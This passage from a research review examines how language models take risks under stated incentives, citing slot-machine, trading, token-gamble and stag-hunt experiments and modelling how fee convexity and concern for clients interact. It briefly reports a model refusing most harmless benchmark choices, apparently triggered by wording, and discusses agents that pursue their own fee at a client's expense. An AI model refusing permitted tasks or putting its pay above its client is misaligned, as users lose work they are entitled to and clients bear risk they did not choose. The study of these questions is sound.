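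| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Every model went bankrupt more often at the slot machine when it chose its own bets. Part of this difference is mechanical, because a model that bets $10 a round has to lose at least ten times before its $100 is gone, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average.

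Lee and colleagues ran a version in which both groups had the same maximum bet. With a limit of $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet the maximum and in 62% when it could bet less. When it could bet less, it made smaller bets but played about twice as many rounds. In a test with LLaMA, the model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet for the whole game and in 85% when it could choose a new bet each round.

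The betting rule did not change what the model stood to gain from a given result, so these findings concern discretion, not incentives. They still matter for tests of incentives, because an agent that can revise its bet after a loss may take risks that a single choice between Safe and Risky would not reveal.

### What the target and reward prompts changed

The instructions to set a target and to maximise the reward come closer to a stated incentive. Lee and colleagues examined them in the investment game, where the model again started with $100 and in each round could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, a $10 stake returned $90 with a 10% chance, $36 with a 25% chance or $18 with a 50% chance. All three gambles return $9 on average, so a model that chooses the 10% chance of $90 over the 50% chance of $18 takes on more variance without increasing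 its expected return.

Telling the models to set a target roughly doubled the average bankruptcy rate across the six models, from 19% to 36%. The instruction to maximise the reward made almost no difference by itself. With a target, the models chose the most variable gamble in 38% to 42% of decisions, compared with 26% to 32% without one.

The target's effect on bankruptcy varied widely between models. It raised the rate by 16 to 33 percentage points in the four commercial models, but by only 3.7 points in LLaMA and 0.3 in Gemma, where the difference could be chance. The figures for the most variable gamble are also less reliable than they look, because many of the GPT models' replies broke off before the final decision and the scoring program then took the last option mentioned. Among complete GPT replies, the share choosing that gamble was 5.5% with neither instruction and 19.6% with a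 target. The target still raised the share, but both shares are much lower than the earlier figures.

A target resembles a threshold bonus, so pursuing one could explain some of the extra gambling. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with $66 left, wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game," which put it in the same position as an agent that gambles for resurrection. But the models set these targets themselves, and could have chosen $100 and stopped. Many also failed to treat the target as a threshold. By a strict count, they raised it during play in 25% to 37% of the games in which the prompt asked for a target, sometimes after reaching it.

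A player trying to reach a distant target also does better with large bets. At this slot machine, a player who wants to turn $100 into $200 succeeds about 45% of the time by always betting just enough to reach $200, or everything if that is not enough. Repeated $10 bets succeed only about 25% of the time, because each bet loses 10% on average. With all five components in the prompt and a limit of $70, GPT-4o-mini bet $21 on average and GPT-4.1-mini $26. Making many bets of that size is a poor way to either reach a distant target or keep the money.

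The effect of the instruction to maximise reward is even harder to reconcile with competent pursuit of that goal, which would have meant leaving the slot machine at once. Instead, the instruction raised the share of the balance that LLaMA and Gemma bet by about 5 percentage points, as much as the target did. Yet an explicit instruction to maximise expected value, which means nearly the same thing, narrowed the bankruptcy gap between chosen and fixed bets in every model that had such a gap. One possible explanation is that the models treated "maximise your reward" as encouragement to play, and calculated only when the wording called for a calculation.

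Miscalculation also seems to play a part. Among prompts with the same number of components, those that gave both the payout and the probability of winning led to bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 points lower. Models given these numbers still often went bankrupt. Similarly, the small Qwen model that Pham and colleagues questioned about the AI race could recall the rules but could seldom work out expected payoffs.

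To test for imitation, Lee and colleagues showed the commercial models a worked example in which a player kept raising the bet. Bankruptcy rose in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so the researchers conclude that imitation explains little. The test shows that these models rarely copy an example in their prompt, but it does not rule out that they chase losses because they learned from human writing about gamblers. Their replies do contain more mentions of winning money back when they choose their own bets.

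### Following instructions at a loss

Simulated trading provides clearer evidence that language models follow their instructions. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another. A prompt told each agent what kind of trader to be, such as a value investor, who compares the price with what the share is worth, or a momentum trader, who follows recent price movements. In one example, a speculator agent correctly calculated that a share with an expected dividend of $1.40 was worth $28 at an interest rate of 5%, and offered to sell at $29.50.

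The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. A momentum trader, for example, could keep paying $35 for a share that would eventually be redeemed for $28. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models try to follow their instructions accurately and do not inherently maximise profit, which he presents as a fundamental difference from human traders.

Models also adjust how much risk they take when instructed to. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave investor questionnaires to models from three families under different instructed attitudes to risk. GPT's average risk score was 11 when it was told to be risk averse, 22 when risk neutral and 39 when risk seeking, and scores for Gemini and Llama rose similarly. In *PortBench* (2026), ten models managed portfolios. Changing the client profile from conservative to aggressive raised the share of risky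 assets by about 17.5 percentage points, and portfolio volatility rose for nine of the ten models.

Evidence from live trading supports the same conclusion. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two fleets of agents for six months and attributes their behaviour more to the settings around the models than to the models' reasoning. A slider determined how much the agents borrowed, both in calm markets and in markets up to 5.7 times as volatile.

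These results all involve explicit instructions about strategy or risk. A fee is at most an implicit instruction, and a model that reliably obeys "be aggressive" might ignore "you will receive 20% of the gain". But the results make obedience the first explanation to rule out when a model takes more risk after reading about a bonus, because the model may have interpreted the bonus as the client's request for more risk.

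### Newer models and contracts that pay for effort

The models in the slot-machine study are now far less capable than the leading models, and Lee and colleagues leave frontier-scale models to future work. Some newer models were much better at acting on a stated payoff, but in a task without gambling.

In the game that Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, devised, an agent can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay to look up a hazard that threatens another agent's decision. The team succeeds only if the agent looks up the hazard. Success is worth 1, and the agent receives a share α of it. If looking up the hazard costs *k*, helping is better for the agent when

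α > 0.35 + *k*.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share of more than 45%. Below that, the agent loses by helping, even though helping may still benefit the team. The gold miner has the same problem, except that the agent's cost is the lookup rather than hard work.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched between helping and the alternative close to the point given by the formula, with an average error of 1.3 percentage points across nine costs. It never helped when helping was worth 0.05 less than the alternative, and always helped when it was worth 0.05 more. The open-weight model Nemotron-3 Ultra switched nearly as sharply.

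By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping reduced its own payoff, even though it identified the better-paying option correctly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 also identified the better-paying option every time. It helped in 14.8% of decisions just below the switching point and in 46.3% of all decisions below it, so it must have helped more often when the sacrifice was larger, which no payoff-maximiser would do. Some of the models' written explanations mentioned the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

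These results rule out miscalculation as the reason Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 departed from the stated payoff. They also show that a model can follow a stated payoff very closely when the comparison is simple. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the payoff or obeyed the game's instructions, because the game assigned it the private payoff as its objective.

The experiment provides little evidence about risk-taking because Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that each choice had a certain result, and the agent could not choose a riskier option. Related work on contracts for language models has the same limitation. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) analyse a linear contract, under which an agent receives a fixed share of the value of its output and decides which model to use and how much computation to spend. They find that the agent switches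 to a different model once its share passes a certain level. The agent's hidden choice is about effort and cost rather than risk, and the agents in their simulations are simple trial-and-error algorithms that learn from rewards they receive, not from incentives stated in instructions.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) helps distinguish a model that pursues a reward from one that imitates people who do. Its prompts offer a language model money for each correct answer, ask it to behave like a human, do both, or do neither. If pay affects the model only when it is also asked to behave like a human, imitation is the likely explanation. If pay affects it without that request, the request is not needed to produce the effect. Like Su's trial, in which incentive wording had no detectable effect on success, this experiment measures performance on tasks.

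### Risk attitudes before any incentive

A model that chooses Risky when offered a bonus might have chosen it anyway. Measuring the effect of pay therefore requires an estimate of how much risk the model takes without pay, which varies widely between models.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles and compared their answers with those of a risk-neutral decision-maker. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came close to this standard, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Models the paper classes as conversational had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from risk neutrality.

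Conversational models also changed their answers when the same two gambles appeared in a different order or were worded as losses instead of gains. Reasoning models' answers changed much less. Pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell into the conversational group and its mathematical version into the reasoning group. This difference may partly explain the slot-machine results, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the heaviest gamblers there, was among the conversational models here.

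Investment agents seldom see exact probabilities. When Ge and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a list of past results, every leading model moved away from the risk-neutral standard, and the conversational models moved far from it. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it is better evidence that conversational models differ from the others than of how either kind would manage a portfolio.

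*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) includes an investment task in which six models and 100 people used noisy signals to judge how risky a market was, then chose how boldly to invest. They also steered a drone past obstacles and decided how urgently patients needed care. For each task, Sun and colleagues measured how bold a model's decisions were at a given level of perceived risk. This distinguishes a model that misjudges the danger from one that accepts it, which a count of risky choices cannot do.

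The six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in the investment and medical tasks. In the drone task, Grok 4 went from most cautious to boldest. The other five kept the same order in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was set aside only after the results were known, and five models is a small sample. The models also differed less from one another than people did, so a client who uses several of them to get a mix of attitudes may get less variety than they would from several people.

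*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a more controlled portfolio task, in which the model is given each asset's average return and standard deviation and picks one asset. The researchers use these choices to estimate how much extra return the model requires for extra risk. The paper warns that a preference measured this way may not hold outside the task, as economists have also found with people.

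If a reasoning model that is close to risk neutral pursued its own fee, the theory of pay predicts that it would choose by E[*w*(*x*)], taking Safe on a 10% share and Risky on the option fee. If it pursued the client's interest, it would take Safe under both. A model's ability to work with expected values therefore does not show whether it will maximise its own expected fee or the client's expected payoff.

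### The shape of pay remains untested

The link between the shape of a stated fee and the risk a language model takes is a prediction from theory. An experiment could test it by giving an AI agent linear, convex and threshold pay for managing the same client portfolio and comparing the variance of its choices. No preprint appears to report such an experiment, though a study may exist elsewhere.

Several experiments change the size of the stakes, but this does not test how the shape of a pay schedule affects risk-taking. Multiplying any pay schedule by a positive constant leaves a risk-neutral agent's ranking of the options unchanged. A risk-averse agent might react to the larger amounts, but its reaction would reflect its taste for risk rather than the effect of a kink or a step in its pay schedule. The same limitation applies to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), where each token a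 model wins may stand for ten dollars.

Models can also react to the size of a number when it has no economic significance. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a change of units that had no consequence for anyone moved one model's rate of cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points. Five models moved in different and often opposite directions. People usually respond modestly to larger stakes and, in any given game, in the same direction. The result therefore counts against the idea that models reproduce human reactions, although they might reproduce a distorted version. An experiment that replaced a 10% share with a 20% option fee would change both the numbers and the shape of the reward, so a researcher could mistake one effect for the other.

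When *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) removed the payment scheme from its prompts, a GPT model's score for economic rationality in choices about risk fell by only 0.004. The score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how consistent a set of choices is with maximising some utility function. A model that always gambled and one that never did could both score highly, so the stable score does not show whether the payment scheme affected how much risk the model took.

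Changing the goal has a different defect, because the new goal may be what the user wants. If a user starts with $100 and asks for $200, an agent that gambles to get there may be serving the user faithfully. A threshold bonus creates a conflict only if the agent is paid for reaching a level while the client wants something else, such as the highest average value. In the slot-machine study, the model set its own target and had no separate client, so no such conflict could arise.

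Changes to the reward rules of live systems have not shown how those rules affect risk-taking either. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) describes a platform that introduced a progressive tax on its agents' rewards and, two days later, several other changes at once. The study measured how much a few agents dominated activity on the platform. It did not measure how much risk agents took, and it could not separate the effects of the changes. Alpha Arena varied whether models could see their rank, but not how an agent's pay depended on its client's results.

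A direct test could offer a model Safe and Risky under two pay schedules, a linear share of about 0.77% of the final value and the fee of 20% of gains above 100. Safe would pay 0.8 under either schedule, while Risky would pay an average of 0.77 under the share and 3.0 under the fee. A model that pursued its pay would therefore choose Safe under the share and Risky under the fee. A bonus of 5 would add a further check, because such a model would choose Risky when the threshold is 110 and Safe when it is 103. A model that merely took the word "bonus" as a request to aim high would have no reason to treat the two thresholds differently.

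Half of the prompts could also say that the client wants the highest average value, which should remove the effect if obedience caused it. Asking the model for the average pay from each option would reveal miscalculation. Using the *Artificial Effort* design with and without a request to act like a human manager would help isolate the effect of imitation. The experimenter would also have to vary the order of the options, because otherwise some conversational models would appear to respond to the fee when they were responding to which gamble came first.

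## How models choose when the outcome belongs to someone else

Researchers have not tested how the structure of a language model's fee affects its risk-taking, but they have varied who receives the outcome of its choices. Several current models become more cautious when they choose for a person instead of for themselves, whereas an older model became bolder when it did so in a game that depends on trust.

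### Tokens for the model, a person or another AI

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, from the organisation Rethink Priorities, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which averages 10 tokens. The researchers raised the sure amount one token at a time. The sure amount at which a model stopped choosing the gamble is its certainty equivalent.

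A risk-neutral model should have a certainty equivalent of 10, but many of the results are 9.50. Any result between 9.5 and 10.5 is consistent with risk neutrality, because a risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9, takes the sure amount when it is 11, and could do either at 10, where the two options are equally good. The fitted curve places the switch at 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10, if the model takes the sure 10, and at 10.5 if it gambles.

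In one version of the task, the model chose for itself. In the others, it chose for a person or another language model and had to estimate what that person or model would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
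| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models in the table reliably distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were most cautious for a person. Llama's shift is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because 10.44 and 9.58 are both within the risk-neutral range. Llama could have produced nearly all of the shift by changing only its choice when the two options were equally good.

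The shifts in Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Opus 5 are too large for that explanation. When Kimi chose for a person, it gave up more than a fifth of the gamble's average to avoid the risk. If this discount grows in proportion to a gamble's standard deviation, Kimi would value the improved version of Risky, which ends at 150 or 70, at about 108 when choosing for itself and 101 when choosing for a person. Safe is worth 104, so Kimi would gamble with its own money but choose Safe for the person.

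This caution may reflect the models' estimates of what people prefer more than any sense of responsibility. Most people are risk averse, so a model that estimates a typical person's preferences should arrive at a figure below 10. GPT-5.6 Sol may have ignored the person or assumed they wanted the highest average. The researchers favour the view that models like Sol simply maximise expected value.

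The comparison of older and newer models supports this. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Most of the older models could also calculate the average, but they more often chose against it because of details in the scenario.

### Consequences and larger stakes

The tokens had no use outside the experiment, so the researchers also told the models what the final number of tokens would determine. If the tokens were for the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant either more computing hardware (GPU cores) or stronger steering of that AI's future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. If they were for a person, that person would receive $10 per token.

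Adding a consequence reliably changed the models' choices in 20 of the 42 comparisons with usable data, and in 18 of those 20 the models became more cautious, moving towards the sure amount. Most changes were small, and only two exceeded one token, both for Opus 5 when the tokens determined steering. Kimi K3 took slightly more risk for a person when money was involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change.

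These consequences rose with the number of tokens, so the experiment varied the stakes and the beneficiary but not the convexity of the reward. It never gave the model a share of a person's gains without a share of the losses. The experiment shows how cautious these models are when they choose for someone else and have no competing reward of their own.

In a separate experiment, the model itself nominally won the money. The gamble paid 50% more or 50% less than its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. As the stakes rose, the four leading models in the test accepted sure amounts further below the average:

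| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

For comparison, an investor with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would accept a discount of 13.4% at every scale. A client who tested one of these models with $1,000 before giving it a much larger account would underestimate how cautious it would be with the larger sum. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect risk neutrality over tokens does not extend to large sums of money.

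Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every scale in this experiment. But with a different prompt and averages from $4 to $200, Llama became more cautious as the stakes rose, so its steadiness across scales may depend on the prompt.

The researchers describe Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other leading models, but their table shows the opposite. When they repeated the same prompt, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6. Opus's certainty equivalent also changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, which is more than the difference between choosing for itself and for a person. Format does not explain that difference, because the comparison of beneficiaries used a single format, but a client could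 not count on Opus to show the same caution if the wording changed.

The newer Opus 5.5 refused every request to choose tokens for itself and 69% of requests to choose them for a person. The researchers suspect that particular wordings triggered the refusals. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

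### A pension fund for teachers

In one of the benchmark's more realistic scenarios, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and must put it into one of two investments for ten years. One has a guaranteed annual return, which the researchers varied, and the other returns either 12% or 2% a year with equal chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse in this scenario, though they were close to risk neutral in the others. In one reply, Sol chose a guaranteed 5.5%, explaining that the gamble was less suitable for a fund responsible for teachers' retirement.

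The researchers treat a guaranteed return of 7%, the average of 12% and 2%, as the risk-neutral switching point. Because returns compound, this is too low for a client who cares about final wealth. After ten years, the risky investment turns 100 into either 311 or 122, an average of 216. A guaranteed investment would have to return 8.0% a year to match that average. An investor with logarithmic utility would accept 6.9%. Sol accepted 5.5% in that reply, so it was more cautious than a logarithmic investor.

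The scenario differed from the token game in several ways at once. It gave the model a professional role, a ten-year horizon and a vulnerable group of beneficiaries, and models' training data probably includes a lot of advice about such situations. The models' written explanations mention the teachers' security, but the researchers warn that such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice. Still, the result suggests that a model's behaviour with abstract tokens is a poor guide to how it would manage a pension.

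### Responsibility for a silent partner

People often become more cautious when they are responsible for someone else. Charness and Jackson (2009), in *The role of responsibility in strategic risk-taking*, tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which two players choose between Stag and Hare without communicating. Hare pays 8 whatever the other player does. Stag pays 9 if both players choose it and 1 if only one does. A risk-neutral player should choose Stag only if the other player has at least a seven in eight chance of choosing it too.

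In one treatment, each player decided only for themselves. In the other, each player had a silent partner who received the same payoff but made no decision. The 96 participants spent 15 rounds in each treatment. Players chose Stag 61.2% of the time when deciding only for themselves and 43.9% when they had a partner.

Individuals varied widely around this average. Of the 48 people who made decisions in both treatments, 32 behaved much the same in each. Of the other 16, 14 were more cautious when they had a partner. Charness and Jackson suggest that these 14 may have wanted to avoid blame or learned that responsibility calls for caution.

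*The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking* (DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Two copies played each other for 15 rounds, with a summary of the earlier rounds in the prompt. The instructions described the silent partners, but no person or model played them.

| Player | Chose Stag for itself | Chose Stag for a pair |
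|---|---|---|
| People | 61.2% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, options renamed A and B | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told it was a man | 78.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told it was a woman | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told it was competitive | 17.9% | 89.3% |

When GPT-4o-mini played for itself, its choices matched people's almost exactly. The match is probably a coincidence, since it disappeared when the researchers removed the words "Stag" and "Hare". Responsibility for someone else's outcome made the model take more risks, although it made people more cautious. This effect also depended on the persona the model was given. With five of the seven personas tested, responsibility made the model more cautious too.

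DeAngelo and colleagues treated all 15,000 choices in each main treatment as independent, although the two copies usually settled on one option and stuck with it. Even if each session counted as a single observation, the main result, a difference of 15 percentage points, would still be about five times its standard error. The result with neutral labels is much weaker. Each session contained 30 choices, so the 139 choices of Stag for a pair could have come from as few as five of the 150 sessions, and the 48 for the model itself from as few as two.

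A player may choose Stag because it trusts the other player to cooperate, not because it likes risk, and the mention of a team may have encouraged that trust. One variation largely removes this problem by replacing the other player with a program that chose Stag at random seven times in eight. Against this program, Stag and Hare both average 8, but Stag has more variance. GPT-4o-mini chose Stag 74% of the time for itself and 88% of the time for a pair. However, these percentages are consistent with a sample of 375 choices per treatment, which would be only 25 sessions.

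GPT-4o-mini chose Stag in more than a third of rounds against a program that chose Stag half the time, even though Stag's average payoff against that program is only 5. Poor calculation or slow learning about the opponent explains this better than a willingness to take risks for a partner.

The bolder choices did not harm the partners in the main experiment. The two active players' combined payoff averaged 17.4 when GPT-4o-mini played for a pair and 16.9 when it played for itself, because copies of one model coordinate easily. Playing for a pair lowered the average among people from 16.5 to 15.8. A cautious agent can therefore leave its principal worse off when a good outcome depends on cooperation.

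The results do not contradict the Rethink Priorities benchmark. In that benchmark, the odds were known and the beneficiary received the whole outcome, while here the odds depended on another player and the model shared the payoff. The benchmark also tested much newer models.

### Adjusting to a partner's caution

An agent might also learn what someone wants by watching that person's choices. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, using pairs of agents based on Llama-3.3-70B. Each agent had a cautious, neutral or bold persona and chose a position on a scale, where positions further along offered a larger reward and a greater chance of a loss. The midpoint between their positions determined the result, which they shared equally.

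In pairs of language models acting out personas, both agents moved towards their partner's position, as people had in the same task. But in a statistical model fitted to their choices, the partner's outcome had an average weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people, and 42% of the agents gave it no positive weight. The cautious agents also moved further than the bold ones, whereas among people the bold partner moved further. The agents were not serving clients, but the result is still a reason to doubt that an agent will adopt a client's caution merely because it can observe it.

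### Whose attitude to risk should the agent use?

How cautious an agent should be on a client's behalf depends on the client's own attitude to risk. A risk-neutral client would prefer the improved version of Risky to Safe, but a client with logarithmic utility would value the improved Risky at about 102.5 and prefer Safe.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) explains why knowing a person's goals is not enough to decide such cases. Suppose a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or face a 10% chance of losing 18 years. A risk-neutral patient who values every year equally would take the chance, because the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-averse patient could value the years in the same way and still prefer the certain loss. A growing number of decision theorists accept both choices as rational. Anyone who chooses for a patient therefore has to adopt an attitude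 to risk, as well as know the odds and how much the patient values each outcome.

#### The principal's own attitude

The obvious attitude to risk for a model to adopt is that of the person whose outcome is at stake. The benchmark's researchers take a version of this view from *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* (2024), by Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán. In this version, an AI agent should have the attitude to risk that best fulfils its user's goals, and it is misaligned if it is bolder or more cautious than that.

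Some philosophers defend deferring to a person's attitude to risk by arguing that it helps determine which gambles are in that person's interest. Others argue that overriding it would fail to respect the person's autonomy. In 2023, Nicholas Makins similarly argued that doctors should consider their patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*.

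Thoma doubts that either argument works for every kind of attitude. Some people may value safety for its own sake, and an agent that gambles with their money deprives them of something even if it wins. For others, caution may only be a habitual way of pursuing money. Such a client who ends with 150 has everything they wanted, even if they would have chosen Safe themselves. A cautious person may also be glad to have a bolder agent.

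This objection is much weaker when the client has given instructions about risk. Thoma notes that someone who agrees to act as another person's proxy appears to take on an obligation to follow their instructions. An investment agent with a written mandate is such a proxy. More often, the client has said little about risk, and fitting a model to the client's preferences is itself a technical problem.

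#### A cautious default

Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance*, proposed that an agent should defer to a person's attitude to risk if the agent knows it, and otherwise use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This excludes extreme caution, such as refusing every investment that could lose a penny. She argues that a person could complain that the agent was too bold, but could not reasonably complain that it was too cautious within these limits.

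It isn't clear why only boldness should give grounds for complaint, and Thoma points out that Buchak's paper does not explain this. In the pension example, a client whose agent accepts a guaranteed 5.5% a year ends with 171. If the gamble would have returned 2% a year, the agent's caution saved the client 49. If it would have returned 12%, caution cost the client 140, and the client has an obvious complaint.

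Caution is also hard to justify when the safe option is bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that an agent may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even if its expected utility is lower. She finds this easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. For example, a client with 100 might need 120 to keep their home. Safe ends at 104, so they would certainly lose it, while even the original Risky gives them a 50% chance of keeping it.

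#### Risk neutrality across many clients

An agent that serves many people could instead maximise the average outcome. Suppose it chooses the improved version of Risky for each of 1,000 clients, with independent results. The average final value across clients has an expected value of 110 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so it is almost certain to be higher than with Safe.

Each client still has an even chance of ending at 70. The reduction in risk helps a client only if clients share their gains and losses, as members of a pooled fund do. The reduction also depends on the bets being independent, since correlated bets leave much of the risk in place.

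Deferring to each client can leave a group of clients with less in total than they could have had. Suppose an agent serves two clients with logarithmic utility and can take a gamble in which a single coin flip gives one client 150 and the other 70. Each client would prefer Safe, so an agent that defers to both would choose it. They would then have 208 in total, whereas the gamble was certain to give them 220. If the clients agreed in advance to split the gamble's result equally, each would end with 110 and neither would bear any risk.

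Without such an agreement, choosing the gamble means accepting that one client will have 150 and the other 70 in return for a larger total, so the decision involves inequality as well as risk. Buchak (2026) argues that the two problems are closely connected and proposes a single framework for both choosing on another person's behalf and distributing benefits and burdens among several people.

For an agent that manages separate accounts, risk neutrality is therefore the hardest of the three attitudes to justify to a client who loses. It is easier to justify in a pooled fund, or for small, frequent decisions whose gains and losses average out within one client's account. When one client's savings depend on a single large bet, the agent should normally follow that client's attitude to risk. If it doesn't know the client's attitude, it should ask before falling back on a default.

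## Whether pro-social training weakens the effect

Several models in the Rethink Priorities benchmark took less risk for a person than for themselves. Developers train most current models to give weight to other people's interests, and this pro-social training might protect a client whose agent has a convex fee. It could make the agent more cautious under every pay schedule, or it could make the agent respond less to the pay schedule. Almost all of the evidence on language models concerns the first possibility.

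### Lower risk and a weaker response

Suppose a researcher lets an agent divide a client's money between Safe and Risky and records the percentage it puts into Risky. The researcher tests one model before and after pro-social training, and pays it either 10% of the final value or 20% of gains above 100. One equation describes the four averages:

risk = *a* + *b*·convexity + *c*·training + *d*·(convexity × training).

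Convexity is 0 for the plain share and 1 for the option fee. Training is 0 before the pro-social training and 1 after it. The option fee raises the original model's risk by *b* and the trained model's risk by *b* + *d*, so *d* measures moderation, which is how much training changes the response to the fee. The coefficient *c* measures how much training changes risk under the plain share.

Some invented numbers show the difference:

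| Version of the model | 10% share | Option fee | Effect of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| After training that lowers the level | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| After training that weakens the response | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Training that lowers the level has *c* = −20 and *d* = 0, while training that weakens the response has *c* = 0 and *d* = −30. Both protect the client under the option fee, so a test that used only that fee could not tell them apart. The difference would matter if the client later agreed to a steeper fee that added 60 points to the original model's risk. The model with the lower level would put 70% into Risky. The model with the weaker response would put in 45%, assuming it still responded a quarter as strongly as the original.

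Whether training weakens the effect can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In the table, the option fee multiplies the odds of a unit of money going into Risky by 5.4 before training, and by 9 after the training that lowers the level. That training therefore strengthened the response to the fee in odds but left it unchanged in percentage points. Percentage points are the more natural scale for a client because they correspond to money at risk. If training leads the agent to put nothing into Risky under either schedule, its response to the fee can't be measured on any scale, though a larger fee might still move it.

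### How much concern for the client is enough

Theory predicts moderation if training makes the agent give weight to the client's result. Let that weight be λ, and let the agent put the remaining 1 − λ on its own fee. A risk-neutral agent then maximises

λE[*x* − *w*(*x*)] + (1 − λ)E[*w*(*x*)].

Under the fee of 20% of gains above 100, Safe is worth 6.2 more than Risky to the client on average and 2.2 less to the agent, so the agent prefers Safe when

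6.2λ > 2.2(1 − λ),

which means when λ exceeds about 0.26. An agent could thus give its own fee almost three times as much weight as the client's money and still make the right choice. If the client is risk averse, with logarithmic utility, and the agent weighs the client's certainty equivalent instead of the average, a λ of about 0.18 is enough.

Rearranging the agent's objective shows why concern for the client affects *d*:

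λE[*x*] + (1 − 2λ)E[*w*(*x*)].

As λ rises from zero to one half, the weight on the pay schedule falls from one to zero. It reaches zero because the fee only moves money from the client to the agent, and at one half the agent values money to either of them equally. Under a plain share, by contrast, a risk-neutral agent ranks options by their average final value whatever λ is. Concern for the client doesn't change that ranking, so *c* is zero and the whole effect of training appears in *d*.

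Training that only makes the agent more risk averse about its own pay, by contrast, can lead it to reject gambles that are good for the client and still accept bad ones. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and private wealth of 1. On a 10% share, it values the improved Risky, which ends at 150 or 70, at 11.3 including its wealth, and Safe at 11.4. It therefore chooses Safe, although a risk-neutral client would prefer the gamble. Under the option fee, the same agent values the original Risky at about 2.6 and Safe at 1.8, so it takes a gamble that almost no client would want.

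A stronger fee raises the λ at which the agent switches to Safe. How far it can rise depends on who pays:

| Agent's share of gains above 100 | λ needed if the client pays | λ needed if the client does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

When the client pays the agent's reward, a λ of one half is always enough. But a training reward, or a bonus that exists only in a prompt, doesn't come out of the client's money, so a large enough one outweighs any concern for the client short of λ = 1. Moderate concern for others may therefore protect a human fund manager's clients better than an AI agent's.

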